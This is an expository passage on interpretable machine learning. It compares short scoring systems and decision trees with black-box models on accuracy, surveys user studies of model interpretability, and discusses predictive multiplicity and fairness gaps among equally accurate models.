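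Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result with even fewer features in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). On records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, a linear classifier using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. About 45% of the defendants reoffended within two years, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time, and matching COMPAS does not require high accuracy. A more flexible black box with seven features did no better than COMPAS, which suggests that much better predictions are not possible from these records.

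Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, using about 250,000 records from Kentucky as well as 1,954 from Broward County. In Kentucky, boosted trees were the most accurate black box on all 12 tasks, but the best interpretable model was never more than 1.5 percentage points of AUC behind. In Broward County, the largest gap was 2.6 points.

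However, the best interpretable models were not short scores. In Kentucky, RiskSLIM did worse than the other interpretable methods. Its table for predicting any new conviction within two years had three lines, all about the number of prior arrests. One of the more accurate models had 28 yes/no conditions drawn from 14 features. A reader can follow such a model, but a judge would not add it up in their head. The evidence that interpretable models match black boxes is therefore stronger for models of this size than for tables of three to five lines.

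Using a model outside the place where it was trained reduced accuracy more than making it simple did. Wang and colleagues trained models to predict any new offence within two years. Black boxes and other standard models lost 3.5 to 6.0 points when trained in Kentucky and tested in Broward County. When trained in Broward County and tested in Kentucky, they lost 5.1 to 8.6 points, and the interpretable models lost 4.6 to 12.0. A county that can fit a small model to its own records may therefore do better with it than with a complex model from elsewhere.

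### A seizure score tested in other hospitals

The seizure data described earlier also produced 2HELPS2B, a score that doctors tested on new patients. Its name is a mnemonic for its six items. The score gives 2 points for brief rhythmic discharges in a recording of brain activity, and 1 point each for an earlier seizure and for four other patterns in the recording. A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, 1 means 12%, and 2 means 27%.

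Rudin and Ustun report an average AUC of 0.819 in cross-validation, ranging from 0.776 to 0.849 across the five parts of the data. The average calibration error was 2.7%. In 2020, Aaron Struck and colleagues tested the score on 2,111 other patients from six medical centres, with a calibration error of 4.0%, under the 5% limit they had set. They also concluded that one hour of monitoring is enough for patients who score 0, while those who score 1 need 12 hours and those who score 2 or more need at least 24.

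Few optimised scores have passed such a test. Passing shows that the predicted risks remain accurate in other patients, which matters for a tool used to decide who gets a scarce monitor. The study did not include a black-box model, so it does not show whether one would have done better.

### The Rashomon set

When many different models fit the same data about equally well, it is more likely that one of them is small. Leo Breiman, a statistician, called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best:

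R(F, θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + θ}

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f\* is the model with the lowest loss, and θ is the margin. If the best model makes 90 errors on 500 cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that makes at most 95 errors. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that belong to this set.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use the Rashomon set to show that a simple and accurate model exists before anyone has found one. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a certain distance, where distance measures how different two models are. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and every model within that distance of it, it must also contain a simple model. Rudin adds that if the set contains four such regions that do not overlap, it contains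 at least four simple models.

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that randomness in the outcomes tends to make the set large. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on whether they happen to find a job, which can't be known in advance. Studies cited in the paper estimate that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong or noisy.

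Random errors in the labels reduce the differences between models' error rates. Suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%, and random errors then reverse 20% of the labels. The first model's error rate becomes 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's becomes 29%. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3, so a Rashomon set with a margin of 4 points now includes the second model.

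Semenova and colleagues describe a longer path that includes the choices of the person who builds the model.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Noise in the outcomes increases the variance of the loss | Proofs for several kinds of noise |
| 2. Higher variance widens the gap between training and test error | Proof that an upper limit on the gap rises; experiments with decision trees on four datasets |
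| 3. The analyst notices the gap and switches to a simpler class of models | Simulations in which cross-validation chose shallower trees as noise increased |
| 4. Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class | Experiments on 19 datasets; a proof for decision trees under further assumptions |

The variance in the first step is e(1 − e) for a model with error rate e. In the example above, the noise raises this variance from 0.09 to 0.19 for the first model. With 500 training cases and a Rashomon set of about 24 million models, the upper limit in the second step rises from 11 to 15 percentage points (at 95% confidence). The actual gap may not rise with the upper limit, so the experiments are needed to check whether it does.

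Rudin states that the argument requires outcomes that are noisy enough and a simpler class of models that can approximate the more complex class well. Rudin and colleagues write that most real tabular datasets seem to have large Rashomon sets, but that it is easy to construct cases where the set is tiny. The argument also shows only that a simpler model exists, which may be larger than a five-line table. Noise depends on what the records contain, so outcomes that look random in one dataset may be partly predictable from a more informative one.

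Semenova and colleagues found that when the Rashomon set was large, most standard methods performed about equally well. As an easy check for a large set, they suggest running several of these methods first and searching for a small model if the results are close. In the prison data, eight of the nine methods, including SLIM, had AUCs of 0.72 or 0.73 for predicting any arrest. For fatal violence, the AUCs ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, and SLIM did not match the best methods.

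### Where larger models win

Recent benchmarks provide stronger evidence for complex models. In January 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues published a new version of TabPFN in *Nature*. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables to make predictions on new ones. On datasets with up to 10,000 cases, it outperformed a combination of the strongest earlier methods in 2.8 seconds, even though those methods had been tuned for four hours. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that Nick Erickson and colleagues launched the same year, foundation models did best on smaller datasets, boosted trees remained strong competitors, and plain linear models ranked near the bottom.

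Neither comparison included short scoring systems, and a ranking does not show how large the gaps between methods are, since a method can come first on every dataset by only half a point. But the results weaken one argument for small models, that complex models need a lot of data to be worth using.

Some gaps in medicine are larger. Matthew Churpek and colleagues (2016) used the records of 269,999 patients in five hospitals to compare ways of predicting which patients on ordinary wards would die, suffer cardiac arrest or need intensive care. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.80, while the Modified Early Warning Score, which adds points for a few vital signs, reached 0.70. But clinicians had designed that score by hand, so the comparison does not show how well an optimised score would have done.

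Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical predictions. Machine learning was no better on average in the comparisons with a low risk of bias, and did better mainly in those with a high risk of bias. This supports simple models in general, but it doesn't show that short scores are as accurate, because a logistic regression can have 20 decimal coefficients.

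Images and text have to be turned into meaningful features before a score can use them. A score cannot sensibly give 3 points because a particular pixel is dark, since the same tumour can appear anywhere in a scan. RiskSLIM's score for mammograms uses the shape and margin of a mass, which a radiologist has already judged. 2HELPS2B likewise depends on a neurologist who can recognise the EEG patterns. If a neural network extracts the features instead, as with RegScore's heart scans, a reader can check only how the points are added up.

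Short scores for text can use word counts, but these may not work on text from other sources. Ustun and Rudin's spam score adds points for dollar signs and for the words "remove" and "free", and subtracts points for "HP" and "George". The legitimate e-mails in this dataset came from people at Hewlett-Packard, one of whom was called George, so those last two words would be useless in most other inboxes.

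### Three separate losses

A scoring system can lose accuracy because its points are whole numbers, because it uses few features, or because it adds up features separately and so ignores interactions. Comparing a score only with a random forest shows the combined effect of these losses. Including intermediate models in the comparison can separate them, as the averages from Jung and colleagues show.

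| Source of the loss | Models to compare | Average loss of AUC on 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Few features, decimal weights against whole-number points | Less than 1 point |
| Sparsity | Regression with all features against a five-feature score | About 0 |
| No interactions or curves | Random forest against regression with all features | About 5 points |

On these datasets, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from using a linear model. Shortening that model and rounding its weights reduced accuracy very little on average, although individual datasets may differ. In Kentucky, though, the model's length probably mattered more, because RiskSLIM's three-line table did worse than a 28-line model that also adds up points.

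The third loss comes from curved effects and from interactions between features. A straight-line regression gives each extra unit of a measurement, such as heart rate, the same effect, but both very low and very high values may be dangerous. In the study by Churpek and colleagues, a straight-line regression reached 0.74, one that allowed curves reached 0.77, and the random forest reached 0.80. A score can capture curves by giving separate points for several ranges of a measurement, though this makes the table longer. The remaining 0.03 probably came largely from interactions, which a score cannot capture unless someone adds a combined feature, such as "over 60 and has a fever".

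In the extreme case, interactions can make a score no better than chance at ranking patients. Suppose that patients react badly if they take exactly one of two drugs, but not if they take both or neither, and that all four combinations are equally common. Whatever points the two drugs get, the score's AUC is 0.5, and even the best threshold misclassifies one patient in four. A decision diagram with three questions classifies every patient correctly. The diagram is still more accurate when outcomes are noisy. If chance reverses 20% of the outcomes, the diagram is wrong for 20% of patients and the best score for 35%. Rudin's second condition fails here because the simple class cannot approximate the complex one.

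A poor search can cause a fourth loss of accuracy, unrelated to the model's form. In the prison data, decision trees built by CART, a greedy method, predicted fatal violence no better than guessing. Rudin and Ustun warn that a vendor could use such results to argue that only a black box is accurate enough, although a better search might find a good small model. In their sleep apnoea study, two standard methods needed eight features to detect as many patients as SLIM did with five.

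### What comparison would settle the matter

For a particular decision, the fairest test compares the best small model with the best large one on the same recent cases from the place that will use them. An expert-made score or a CART tree is not an adequate stand-in for the best small model, nor is an untuned random forest for the best large one. The test should also include models of intermediate size. If the small model loses accuracy because it misses an interaction, a combined feature or a decision diagram may recover it, and if the loss comes from sparsity, adding two lines to the score may be enough.

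The measure of accuracy should fit the decision the model will inform. AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a hospital that can monitor 50 patients needs to know how many seizures it would catch by monitoring the 50 that each model ranks highest. A model with a lower AUC can do better on this count. The hospital should also consider which inputs each model needs, because a complex model that relies on 64 features may lose its advantage if staff often leave half of them blank.

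Many tests are too small to show whether a small model loses accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of cases. With 1,000 test cases, the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 2 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish a loss of 1 point from no loss. The margin would be about 1.4 points with the 1,954 records from Broward County and about 0.1 with Kentucky's 250,000. The hospital needs to decide before the test how much accuracy it would give up for a model its staff can read. If it would accept a loss of 1 point and the test puts the loss between 0.2 and 1.8 points, it needs more cases before it can choose.

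## Whether people understand and use small models better

A loan officer who can work out any client's result from the credit table may still make poor decisions with it. Besides predicting the model's output, the officer should trust it suitably, following it when it is likely to be right and departing from it when it is not. They should also notice its mistakes and make better final decisions than they would with a black box. In experiments, people have often done well on one of these and badly on another.

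### Pricing apartments with an open or a closed model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all four outcomes in experiments with 3,800 paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The short version, much like a scoring system in dollars, added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. The long version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

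Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which the short and long versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction, so the groups got identical advice and differed only in how much of the model they could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments. Then, for each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The averages for ten ordinary apartments were as follows.

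| | Short, open | Long, open | Short, black box | Long, black box | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Distance between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in own estimate | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

People were best, by a wide margin, at predicting the output of the model that had few weights and displayed them. Showing the weights helped only when there were few. When the model had eight weights, people who saw them all predicted its output worse than people who saw none.

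Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more. Copying its predictions would have given an average error of roughly $170,000, and everybody lost accuracy by adjusting them. People with the short open model adjusted the predictions about as much as people with the long black box. Across both lengths, people who saw the weights strayed about $12,000 further from the model's predictions than people who did not. Having any version of the model cut people's errors by at least a quarter, and the reduction differed little between versions.

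### Missing the model's large mistakes

The last two apartments in the test were chosen to see whether people would notice when the model was wrong. One had a single bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The short formula gives a price of 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too high. People who could see that the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom stayed closer to this price than people with a black box did, although the researchers had expected them to spot the problem more easily. The effect was small. Whether people could see the formula accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how far their estimates were from the model's. The effect appeared again when 750 new participants did the same task with all prices divided by ten.

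In a third experiment, with 1,000 people, the effect disappeared. These participants had estimated every price before they saw any model, so they may already have noticed the odd layouts. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that in the earlier experiments, the weights on the screen had distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suspected anchoring, or staying too close to a number already in mind. People who could see the weights had first worked out the model's inflated price themselves, which could have raised their own estimates.

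The fourth experiment tested the distraction explanation on 800 people, using only the short model. Nobody had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that source of anchoring. Half of the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The table gives the average estimates for two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Size | Model's prediction | Open, no warning | Black box, no warning | Open, warning | Black box, warning |
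|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.5 million | $1.43 million | $1.32 million | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | $1.1 million | $1.03 million | $0.92 million | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people took about $180,000 off the black box's predicted price but only about $70,000 off the open model's. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one. The effect persisted without the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the whole explanation.

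Information overload could explain the result, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The warning told people exactly where to look, so it would have helped anyone who had overlooked the bathrooms for any reason. The open model also showed only two weights and a constant, which is little information to cause overload. Seeing the calculation may instead have made the price look justified. The researchers did not record what people looked at or thought about, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

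The same study contains a good defence of small models. The researchers designed the traps by reading the weights, since anyone who sees a weight of $350,000 for a bathroom can guess which apartments the model will overprice. They acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. A developer could have found the fault the same way and fixed it before release. Readable weights may therefore help someone examine the model even if they don't help someone work through many cases.

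The participants were also lay people who earned $1 to $2.50 and had nothing at stake. A parole board, which sees the same form every week, might learn to check it or might stop looking at it.

### Teachers and estate agents

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, ran two studies with people who knew the field. In one, 168 people who worked in education saw models that predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year. In the other, 168 people from the property business saw models that predicted which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one model that researchers usually call interpretable, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations. Participants predicted each model's output for one case and named the feature that most influenced its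 predictions overall.

People did about equally well with both kinds of model. The published test figures imply that, in each study, only 33 of 160 people predicted one of their two models correctly and the other wrongly. Of those 33, 20 were right about one kind and 13 about the other. That split could easily be due to chance, but the studies were too small to rule out a difference of about ten percentage points.

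Models of the same kind differed in ways the averages don't show. In the housing study, people predicted the tree's output significantly better than that of the linear formula or the black box without SHAP. In both studies, participants found the interpretable models more confusing than the black boxes.

People had the most trouble with the trees when asked to name the most important feature. In the education study, 78% of those who saw the tree answered correctly, compared with 94% for the linear formula, 87% for the black box alone and 96% for the black box with SHAP. In the housing study, the 76 people who saw the tree spread nearly all their answers over three features, while 71 of the 84 who saw the formula chose the same one. Many people with a tree chose the question at the top or one near the bottom.

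These results are weaker evidence against small models than they look. Every participant got an overview of which features mattered most, and darker shading marked these features in the black-box version, so people could partly do the second task by reading the shading. Bell and colleagues also say that the wording of the question confused people, because it came with one pupil or house but asked about the whole model. In the prediction task, people could rely on common sense. A teacher, for example, can guess that a model will predict failure for a pupil with poor first-year grades without knowing anything about how the model works. Such common sense is least useful when the model does something strange, which is when a prisoner or a borrower most needs someone to check it.

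### Choosing the better of two models

Someone who buys a model for a hospital or a bank needs to judge whether it will work there. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested a simple version of this task on 796 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants compared two models that predicted Airbnb prices, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in practice. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right choice.

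Four groups of participants saw bar charts of how much each feature counted. Two groups saw the weights of a linear model, fitted with either the Lasso or ridge regression, which shrinks weights without removing any. A third group saw SHAP values for a black box, and a fourth saw a placebo with bars of random length. The columns below separate results for data with 19 numerical features from results for data with eight more features, most of them categorical.

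| Bars show | Correct choices, 19 features | Correct choices, 27 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression weights | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% |
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The simple models helped a little on the first dataset but did worse than the placebo on the second. The placebo's 60.2% probably came from people choosing the model with the lower error on the example they saw, which was the right choice for six of the ten examples. The charts showed 1 to 19 features, and Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number made a difference.

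This task required no calculation, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people can predict the output of a short open model. It does show that predicting a model's output and judging its quality are different skills. The participants were novices, and a bank's risk analyst might have noticed that certain weights made no sense for New York. Rudin recommends discussing a model with people who know the data and then improving it, which nobody in the study could do.

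### How size and depth affect readers

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output by hand, and then to work it out again after a small change to one input. They compare this to a defence lawyer checking a client's risk score and arguing how a corrected entry would change it. The models were decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks, trained on invented data with features called a, b and c so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

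The researchers counted the elementary operations needed for each answer. In one of their trees, a case that went through five questions took 17 operations and a case that went through ten took 32. As the count rose, people became slower and made more mistakes. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with neural networks. They could not work through the largest networks, although each hidden layer had only three units.

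This study is the clearest evidence that people can work through small models, and it also supports the claim that a model's size matters as well as its type. It is a limited guide to scoring systems because its logistic regression had decimal weights such as −0.26, and participants had to multiply by them and then calculate an exponential. Adding whole-number points such as 5, 5 and 2 is much easier, so the study probably understates how well people would do with a scoring system.

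Slack and colleagues describe six experiments in which Isaac Lage and colleagues tested a total of 900 people on decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. Longer rule sets, extra intermediate concepts and repeated conditions made people slower, but had no significant link with accuracy. Intermediate concepts, such as "unstable" defined by two measurements and then used in later rules, slowed people most. The extra seconds may matter to a doctor in an emergency but would hardly matter to a parole board.

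A tree's total size may matter less than the length of the path a reader has to follow. Rok Piltaver and colleagues (2016) gave 69 people a 98-question survey about classification trees. Difficulty depended most on how deep in the tree a person had to go to answer a survey question. This suggests that the number of question nodes, which most of the learning methods count, is a poor measure of how hard a tree is to use for one case. The same concern applies to decision diagrams, because in van Dijk's comparison the average case had to pass more questions in his diagrams than in the most accurate trees.

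People also do not always prefer the shorter rule. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) cites an experiment with 390 participants whose results cast doubt on whether people accept a set of rules as an explanation because it is simple. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model.

### Tables, trees, weights and points

A rule's layout affects how easily people can use it. In 2011, Johan Huysmans and colleagues gave people credit-scoring problems with the rules laid out in different ways. *The Pragmatic Turn* reports that people were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, in which every case matches exactly one column or row, than with binary trees or written rules. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes two earlier studies with different results. In one, trees worked better than tables for following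 investment strategies. In the other, indented if-then text worked better than both for finding the conditions that matched a case.

People with technical training seem to understand decision trees well. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), 91% of 46 graduate students who had studied machine learning correctly answered one question about a tree, but few loan clerks have studied machine learning.

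Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran one of the largest direct comparisons between trees and linear weights, with 340 participants and 27,600 trials. Participants predicted a neural network's output for a wine or a mushroom, using six features and an explanation in the form of weights, a tree or both. They also had to find one change that would reverse the output. Weights helped most with the wines, where the features' effects were mostly additive, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, where the features interacted. With either form, participants found it harder to find such a change than to predict the output.

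Participants did significantly worse when they had to remember a tree than when they could read it, but there was no such difference for weights. The limits of working memory that Rudin cites may therefore matter little for a printed diagram but a lot for one that a nurse has to memorize. However, the weights and trees in this study only approximated the neural network, so someone could apply the tree perfectly and still get the network's output wrong, which can't happen when the tree is the model.

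Very few studies have tested scoring tables with whole-number points. *How Simple Can It Get?* (Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar, 2026) tested one in a survey of 36 people, most of whom worked in finance or researched AI. The researchers simplified an equation for predicting loan default into several forms. The scorecard gave 5 points each for two conditions, 2 each for two others and 1 each for three more, and flagged anyone with at least 11 of the 17 points. Another form, a "directional rule", only listed which features had to be high and which low.

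For every form, between 92% and 100% of answers were correct about how a given condition affected the prediction. This question was easy because every form states or implies the direction of each effect. A harder question would be whether the scorecard can flag an applicant who meets only one of the 5-point conditions. It can if the applicant also meets both 2-point conditions and at least two of the 1-point conditions (5 + 4 + 2 = 11).

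The finance professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of their assessments and a scorecard or a simple count of conditions in 29%. The AI researchers chose a scorecard or count in 72% of theirs. Nobody could work out a verdict by hand from the directional rule, the professionals' favorite, because it gives no threshold for "high" and no method for combining the features. Lumadjeng and colleagues call the survey exploratory and note that it measured stated preferences, not decisions.

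Nobody appears to have tested decision diagrams with rejoining branches on users, and results for trees may not apply to them. A diagram has fewer nodes, but readers have to trace several paths backwards to see how a case could have reached a shared node. Even the newest studies tend to use trees, often for tasks unrelated to law or medicine. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, 50 people had to predict what a decision tree would do next in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

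### Doctors and judges with real scores

Researchers have also tested scoring systems on their intended users. The HEART score gives 0 to 2 points for each of five items, including age and an electrocardiogram, to estimate the risk to a patient with chest pain. Judith Poldervaart and colleagues (2017) introduced it at nine Dutch hospitals in random order and followed 3,648 patients. Using the score was safe, but doctors did not send significantly more patients home early, which had been one of the hoped-for benefits. The researchers thought doctors had often not followed the score's recommendations.

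Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied the PSA, the points-based tool from the San Francisco case, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received the PSA's results in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the others without them. The tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

Unlike the online experiments, these trials involve experts making decisions with real consequences. But both compare a score with no score, so they can't show whether a black box would have done better or worse. They do show that professionals may largely ignore a tool even when they can read how it works. When that happens, even an accurate, readable score brings little benefit, possibly more because of training, time or professional habit than the form of the model.

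### An experiment that would settle the matter

The best test would combine the strict design of the apartment experiments with real professionals and real cases. The credit score from earlier sections would be suitable because its table, 11-node diagram and 25-node tree all reach the same verdict on any given client. Researchers could randomly assign loan officers to see one of these three forms, only the verdict, as if from a black box, or no model. Any difference among the four groups with a model would then come from what the officers could see. The cases should be past clients whose repayment records are known.

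Some files should contain a planted error, such as a payment delay that the client's bank statements disprove. Others should contain an important fact that the model ignores, such as a new job. The researchers could then measure each outcome separately.

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Correct answers about a client's verdict after one entry changes |
| Suitable trust | How often officers follow right verdicts and override wrong ones |
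| Noticing mistakes | Share of planted errors that officers report |
| Better decisions | Share of final decisions that match what the client later did |

Half of the officers in each group should judge the client before they see the verdict, since this seemed to protect people in the apartment experiments. The study should also run for months, because officers may stop reading a table carefully after the first week.

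To distinguish a group that catches 40% of the planted errors from one that catches 50%, the study would need about 390 flawed files per group. If each officer reviews ten flawed files, that means at least 39 officers per group, and more in practice because some officers are consistently more careful than others.

Comparing models that give identical verdicts is fair, but it leaves out the main argument for black boxes, which is that they may be more accurate. A second stage should therefore give some loan officers the best small model and others the best large model with its usual explanations, then compare the officers' final decisions. A black box that is two points more accurate on its own could still lead to worse lending if officers catch fewer of the errors in its inputs.

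## What a readable model does not show: equally good alternatives and unfairness

A client flagged by the credit table can check every point in it, but cannot tell whether an equally accurate table would have cleared them. A learning program may find many good tables and print only one. From that table alone, a reader cannot see why the lender uses it or whether another would have treated men and women more equally.

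### How far equally good models can disagree

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a limit on how many cases two good models can classify differently. With two classes, whenever two models give a case different verdicts, one of them must be wrong. The number of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the errors of both models added together. If the best model has an error rate of R and the other is at most ε worse, then

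share of cases with different verdicts ≤ 2R + ε

Two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of cases. The credit table misclassified 79 of its 500 training clients, so an equally accurate table could classify as many as 158 of them differently.

Models reach this limit only if they never make the same mistake. This happens in the earlier example of two drugs that are harmful only when a patient takes exactly one of them. The best possible scores there are wrong for a quarter of patients, and they can give four different sets of verdicts, each wrong about a different combination of drugs. Any two sets disagree on half of the patients, and every patient gets a wrong verdict from one of the four.

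Marx and colleagues use two measures of such disagreement. Discrepancy is the largest share of verdicts that would change if the developer switched to one other good model. Ambiguity is the share of people whose verdict would change under at least one other good model. In the drug example, the discrepancy is 50% and the ambiguity is 100%. To calculate ambiguity, they use a solver to find, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier that gives that person the opposite verdict. If this classifier is accurate enough, the person's verdict depends on which good model the developer chooses.

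In records of 5,380 defendants from the COMPAS data, the best linear classifier was wrong in 32.7% of cases. Among classifiers at most one percentage point worse, one changed 17% of the predictions, and 44% of defendants had a prediction that at least one of these classifiers reversed. The share of defendants with a reversible prediction, called the ambiguity, ranged from 4% to 53% across eight sets of criminal-justice records. It can also differ between groups. In the COMPAS records on violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-American defendants and 37.2% for white defendants.

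Two of the classifiers had the same training error and the same test error but very different weights. One added 0.5 points for being 25 or younger and the other added 10.3, although the largest weights in both were between 16 and 20. A defendant who read only the first classifier would conclude that youth hardly mattered.

These classifiers had decimal weights and could use all 18 features, so a search limited to short whole-number tables would find fewer alternatives. A casual search also misses alternatives that exist. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings instead of using the solver, they found an ambiguity of only 10%. For risk scores, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) adapts both measures by counting a person only if their estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount, such as 10 percentage points.

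A second criterion does not always single out one model. Marx and colleagues looked for the good COMPAS models with the smallest difference in accuracy between African-Americans and others, and 102 models were still nearly tied. They recommend that developers report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside the test error. A developer could then give the favourable verdict to people on whom good models disagree, or decide not to use any model.

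### Finding the largest and smallest gap between groups

Langlade and colleagues, whose study produced the credit table, measured how differently good models can treat two groups. They examined scoring systems, building on SLIM, and decision diagrams, building on the program of Florio and colleagues.

Their method first finds the lowest error rate that any model of the chosen kind can reach on the training data, with no penalty for size. It then turns accuracy and size into fixed limits and makes the gap between the groups the new objective:

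minimise gap(h), subject to error(h) ≤ lowest error + ε and size(h) ≤ α

Here h is the model, and α limits the number of non-zero coefficients in a score or question nodes in a diagram. Solving the problem again with "maximise" gives the other end of the range. The solver can prove both results optimal, so every model within the limits has a gap between these two values. The range covers the whole Rashomon set, the collection of nearly optimal models, without listing them.

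The new objective requires adding a constraint to SLIM. The original program minimises the number of cases marked as errors, so it never marks a correctly classified case. The new program infers whether a client is flagged from the client's true class and the error mark. Without the constraint, the solver could change the gap by marking a correctly flagged woman as an error, which would count her as not flagged. The constraint prevents this by allowing only misclassified cases to be marked.

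Langlade and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. Statistical parity is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. Equal opportunity is the same difference, but only among people whose true class is positive. Zero means the rates are equal. In the credit data, a positive prediction means "will default", so the name "equal opportunity" fits less well than it does in hiring.

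The two measures can give different answers. In this invented example, a lender flags clients as likely defaulters:

| | Clients | Defaulters | Defaulters flagged | Others flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The statistical parity gap is 20% − 35% = −15 percentage points. The equal opportunity gap is zero because the lender flags 75% of the defaulters in each group.

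In the paper, a "20% Rashomon set" contains models whose error rate is at most 20% of the way from the best model's error rate to the error rate of always guessing the more common class. Suppose the best model is wrong for 15% of clients, and guessing "no default" for everyone is wrong for 22%. The 20% set then allows an error rate of 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 22% = 16.4%, which is 1.4 percentage points above the best model's, not 20. With 500 clients, that means 82 errors instead of 75. The 1% set allows 15.07%, or 75.35 errors, so only models that tie with the best one qualify.

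### What happens when the models must be small

On the COMPAS data, scores in the 1% set had at least 14 non-zero coefficients, while the 20% set contained scores with only five (four features and the threshold). Even the most equal of these five-coefficient scores predicted reoffending more often for African-Americans than for everyone else, by 18.7 percentage points on average.

The next table shows the results for the credit data. Each entry gives the lowest and highest possible values, in percentage points, of the share of men flagged minus the share of women flagged. A negative number means the model flags women more often.

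| Model | Size limit | 1% set | 10% set | 20% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 15 coefficients | −16.0 to 5.9 | −21.5 to 12.0 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Score | 9 coefficients | No such score | −12.4 to −0.9 | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Diagram | 7 nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −31.0 to 22.9 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Diagram | 4 nodes | −27.2 to 18.1 | −29.2 to 20.2 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

With a cap of nine coefficients, the whole range for the 10% set lies below zero. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a lender who wants a score this small and this accurate cannot avoid flagging women more often. A cap of 15 allows scores that don't do this. The smaller cap also rules out the scores that are worst for women, raising the lower end of the range from −21.5 to −12.4.

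The conclusion about women is weaker than it looks because the figures are averages over five random samples of 500 clients. The upper end averages −0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 10.8. An average this close to zero with such a large spread means that in at least one sample, a score could flag men more often than women. The solver's proof is exact for each sample, but a gap against women is unavoidable in only some of them.

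The gaps are also measured on the training clients, and the solver searches for the most extreme gaps. In a sample of 250 men and 250 women, a fixed rule that would flag 20% of each group in the long run can easily produce a gap of up to 7 points by chance alone. The range for new clients would therefore probably be narrower than the one in the table. The study used only three datasets, and its scores could use only a fixed list of point values, so a score with other whole numbers might have a smaller gap.

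The third dataset is used to predict which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. In the 20% set, every score with fewer than 20 coefficients predicted high earnings more often for men than for women. But even scores with few coefficients could favour women under equal opportunity, which compares only people who did earn that much. Whether a size limit forces a gap between men and women can therefore depend on the measure of fairness.

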